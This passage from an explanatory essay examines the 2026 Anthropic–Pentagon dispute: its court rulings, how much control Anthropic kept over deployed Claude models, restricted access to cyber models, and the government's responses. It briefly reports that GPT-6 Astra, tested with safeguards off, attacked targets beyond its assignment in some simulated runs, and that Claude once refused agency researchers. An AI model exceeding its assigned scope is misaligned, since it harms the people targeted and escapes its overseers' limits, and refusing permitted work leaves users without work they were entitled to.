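If the Pentagon has no interest in either use, Anthropic's limits would have restricted it very little. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says that, to the company's knowledge, the limits had not affected a single mission. The dispute was therefore mainly over who decides in future cases. The two sides also disagreed about what counts as surveillance. Parnell called mass surveillance illegal, while Amodei described a form of it that he thinks current law allows.

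By November, Michael was describing the dispute more broadly. He told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". The court record contains only two limits that Anthropic refused to drop, and neither is a general ban on weapons work.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had based the designation on two different laws, so the case went to two courts, which reached opposite results.

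| | 10 USC 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors and agencies' orders under Trump's directive | The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain |

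In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, in violation of the First Amendment. The Pentagon's entire written justification was Michael's four-page memo, which he finished after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which Lin thought hard to reconcile with Michael's friendly email of March 4. She also found that Hegseth had no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but she stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

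The appeals court had signaled a different view in April, when it refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

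In September the majority held that the 2018 law does not require bad intent. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company cannot change a model after delivery. The majority also thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, regardless of the company's public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law requires bad intent. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

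Some of the majority's evidence is weak. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Lin's order describes what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The researchers were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Any company's model that refuses one task might refuse another at a worse moment, so this risk is not specific to Claude.

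On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant one because it had reversed three rulings in favor of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

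At the start of December, the petition was still pending, according to the latest reports. Anthropic remained barred from the Pentagon's supply chain, but contractors could use Claude for non-Pentagon work and civilian agencies could buy it.

### How much control Anthropic had

The court record is unusually clear about how far Anthropic could set conditions on Claude's use, change it or withdraw it.

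| Power | What Anthropic could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Set conditions | Write two prohibitions into its terms | See the military's prompts or enforce the terms by technical means |
| Change the product | Train the next model to behave differently | Alter a model already on military systems, or avoid the tests each new one must pass |
| Withdraw it | Stop supplying new models | Shut off a model already in use |

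Nothing in the record supports Michael's scenario of a company disabling its model in the middle of a battle. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery.

Anthropic's leverage came mainly from its ability to withhold future models. Unlike a rifle, which works about as well after two years, a frontier model from 2024 is far behind those available in 2026. A military whose supplier stops delivering new models will fall behind within months unless it can find another supplier.

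### Weapons, cloud services and satellite links

A company that sells a tank to its own government does not normally set conditions on how the government uses it. Governments do set such conditions for foreign buyers, as the United States does for the arms it sells. The army owns the tank after the sale, though the manufacturer keeps some influence through spare parts, software and repair manuals.

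Cloud companies have more control because they run the service themselves. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry after press reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

A supplier of satellite links has still more power. In 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend its Starlink service to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet, and Elon Musk refused. The Pentagon responded the following year by signing its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, rather than by trying to ban the company.

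Claude Gov came with terms like those of a cloud service, but the model stayed with the military after delivery, as a weapon such as a tank does. Anthropic therefore had much less technical power over military operations than SpaceX had, yet the Pentagon imposed its harshest penalty on Anthropic.

The harder question is whether a supplier should be able to limit how a general-purpose tool is used. A crane maker may state a maximum load because it knows when the crane will fail, and Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons is similar. On surveillance, however, Anthropic fears that Claude would work too well. Whether to restrict surveillance for that reason is a political judgment, which a democracy normally leaves to its legislature. Amodei replies that the legislature has not caught up with AI.

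The Pentagon also has a practical reason to want uniform terms. A general-purpose tool ends up in thousands of systems, and if each of four suppliers set its own limits, officers would have to know which model each system used. The electric utilities of 1910 did not cause this problem, because they sold electricity regardless of how customers used it.

After the appeals court's ruling, the government could use the 2018 law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*. An article in Lawfare points out that the government does not need extraordinary powers to leave a vendor and could have let Anthropic's contract end.

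### Who gets the strongest cyber models

Companies have had the most freedom with models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29% of simulated runs. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6%. The increase is large, though these were simulations, and real networks have defenders who respond.

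Anthropic decided for itself who could use Mythos, its model with strong cyber skills. In April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access for defensive work. It briefed senior American officials before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later expanded the project by about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries. In September, OpenAI similarly limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios.

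The government wanted Mythos despite the blacklist. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it in the spring, according to press reports cited in Lin's order. In May, Michael told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" and that the whole government was dealing with it.

An AI company can now choose which foreign banks and power grid operators get to find their security flaws first, and those it leaves out stay exposed for longer. This gives unelected people power over other countries' security. Governments used to make decisions of this kind. Until the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and required companies to get a license to export it.

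Anthropic's power is narrower than a state's. It cannot lawfully use Mythos to attack anyone, and its control lasts only until a competitor releases an equally good model. Congress could also require licenses for such models, as it once did for encryption, but until it does, the companies control them.

### How the government responded

Washington answered mostly with tools it already had.

| Response | Existing instrument or new institution | Does it bind companies? |
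|---|---|---|
| Contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI | Existing: ordinary procurement | Only to the terms they signed |
| Exclusion of Anthropic | Existing: a 2018 law, in a new use | Yes |
| Testing of advanced models under a June executive order | Existing: the National Security Agency runs it | No, it is voluntary |
| White House accord, September 29 | New agreement | No |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | New body under an existing official | It has not yet issued any known binding rule |

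The rival suppliers mattered most. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In November, Michael said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". Less than nine months earlier, it had depended on Claude alone for classified work.

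The models that replace Anthropic's may come with similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July statement in which OpenAI says its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. If those terms are as strict as Anthropic's, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that it had punished Anthropic for setting.

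In a memo to employees that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he later apologized for the memo's tone. The news site The Intercept sued to obtain records of the military's contracts with four AI companies. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an intimate relationship between the companies and the military. Hegseth's objection was about who gets to interpret a limit on the use of a model, and a contract shows more about that than a published principle does.

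Four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic and five other companies. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of their boards, according to the Associated Press, but nobody can enforce these promises in court.

In October, Gizmodo reported that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The appointment gives an intelligence official a say over AI policy that might otherwise have gone to the Pentagon or the Commerce Department. But Clayton already has another job, and the force would have more influence if it gained the power to inspect companies or block the release of AI models.

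None of this resembles the government-run project that Aschenbrenner predicted. The companies still own their models and decide when to release them.

### Contractors or independent powers

Much of the dispute suggests that AI companies are contractors that the state can replace. Anthropic refused one contract term and lost its place on classified networks, and three competitors were ready to replace it. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, said the Pentagon could buy from any company it liked.

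The government had much less power over the company as a whole. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion when it went public in November. That is about 400 times the maximum value of its 2025 Pentagon contract. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would have cost it billions in 2026 alone, mainly because they threatened its business with other military contractors. The California injunction blocked the broadest of these measures, so the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic but could not drive away its other customers.

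Anthropic also depends on other companies. It has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion through 2029 on computing from SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI and sells launches and satellite links to the Pentagon. From early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose much of its computing power. This leaves it far from sovereign, although the threat comes from another company rather than the government.

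The view of AI companies as contractors fits the evidence best where several companies offer models of similar quality, as they do for planning and office work. There the government can discipline any one supplier as long as it can still buy from others. When one company is clearly ahead, as Anthropic seems to have been with Mythos in the spring, the government has to negotiate. It negotiated with Anthropic even while telling a court that it could not trust the company.

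The dispute would be harder to resolve if the supplier had a bigger lead over its competitors, because replacing it would then weaken the military. To avoid that, the government would have to compel the company or accept its terms. In February, Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act but blacklisted the company instead, so no court has decided whether the government can force an AI company to supply a model without the company's limits on its use.
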